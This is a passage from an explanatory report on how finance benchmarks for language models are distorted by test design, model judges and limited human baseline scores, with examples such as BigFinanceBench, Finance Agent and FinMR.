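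Requiring a single correct answer inflates scores less obviously. To turn the loan question into a test item, a writer would have to make sure that every expert reached the same ratio. The obvious way is to state in the question that leases count as debt. That makes the marking fair, but it removes the step that was most likely to go wrong. BigFinanceBench set out to exclude questions on which experts could reasonably disagree, and multiple-choice tests have to exclude them. Yet some of the lowest scores in finance come from tests that leave room for such disagreement, including tests on money-laundering alerts and on requests with two defensible readings.

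These distortions affect different tests, so they don't neatly cancel out. An old public set with short questions probably overstates what models can do, while a new private set built from tasks they failed probably understates it. Comparing a model's scores on the two will exaggerate how much harder real work is.

### Judges and human scores

Model judges can err in either direction, as the CFA and Fin-RATE results showed. Artificial Analysis uses three judges for office projects, each from a different company, and always assigns a given check to the same one. This makes comparisons between models fair on any single check. Dividing the checks among judges also reduces favouritism, but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge gives its own company's models five extra points. With a single judge, only that company's models gain the five points. With the checks divided equally among three judges,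 each of the three companies' models gains about 1.7 points, and models from Meta or DeepSeek still gain nothing.

Finance Agent's judges for version 2 also came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If version 2.1 uses similar judges, their favouring their own companies' models can't be the main influence on its ranking. Vals AI ranks OpenAI's best model 21st, while Meta's Wonder Full and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are both within two points of first place. The judges could still share a preference for a certain length or style of answer, and using judges from several companies doesn't correct for that.

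A human score on the same questions, marked the same way, would expose many of these problems at once. If experts also lose marks to faulty answer keys, disputed definitions and strict judges, the gap between their score and a model's is more informative than either score alone. On FinInteract, for example, the best model's low score looks much less poor when compared with the human score. Finance Agent version 2 and FinIndices have no published human score.

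The human scores that do exist are often rough. For FinMR, Deng and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to two instructors, each with more than ten years of experience teaching for professional finance exams. One scored 91% and the other 86%, a difference of about ten questions. Their average, 88.5%, is a better target for a model than 100%. But the official answers came from past exam papers on a document-sharing website, so some of the instructors' apparent mistakes could be errors in the answer key. To find out, someone would have to show the instructors the questions they missed and ask whether they accept the official answers.
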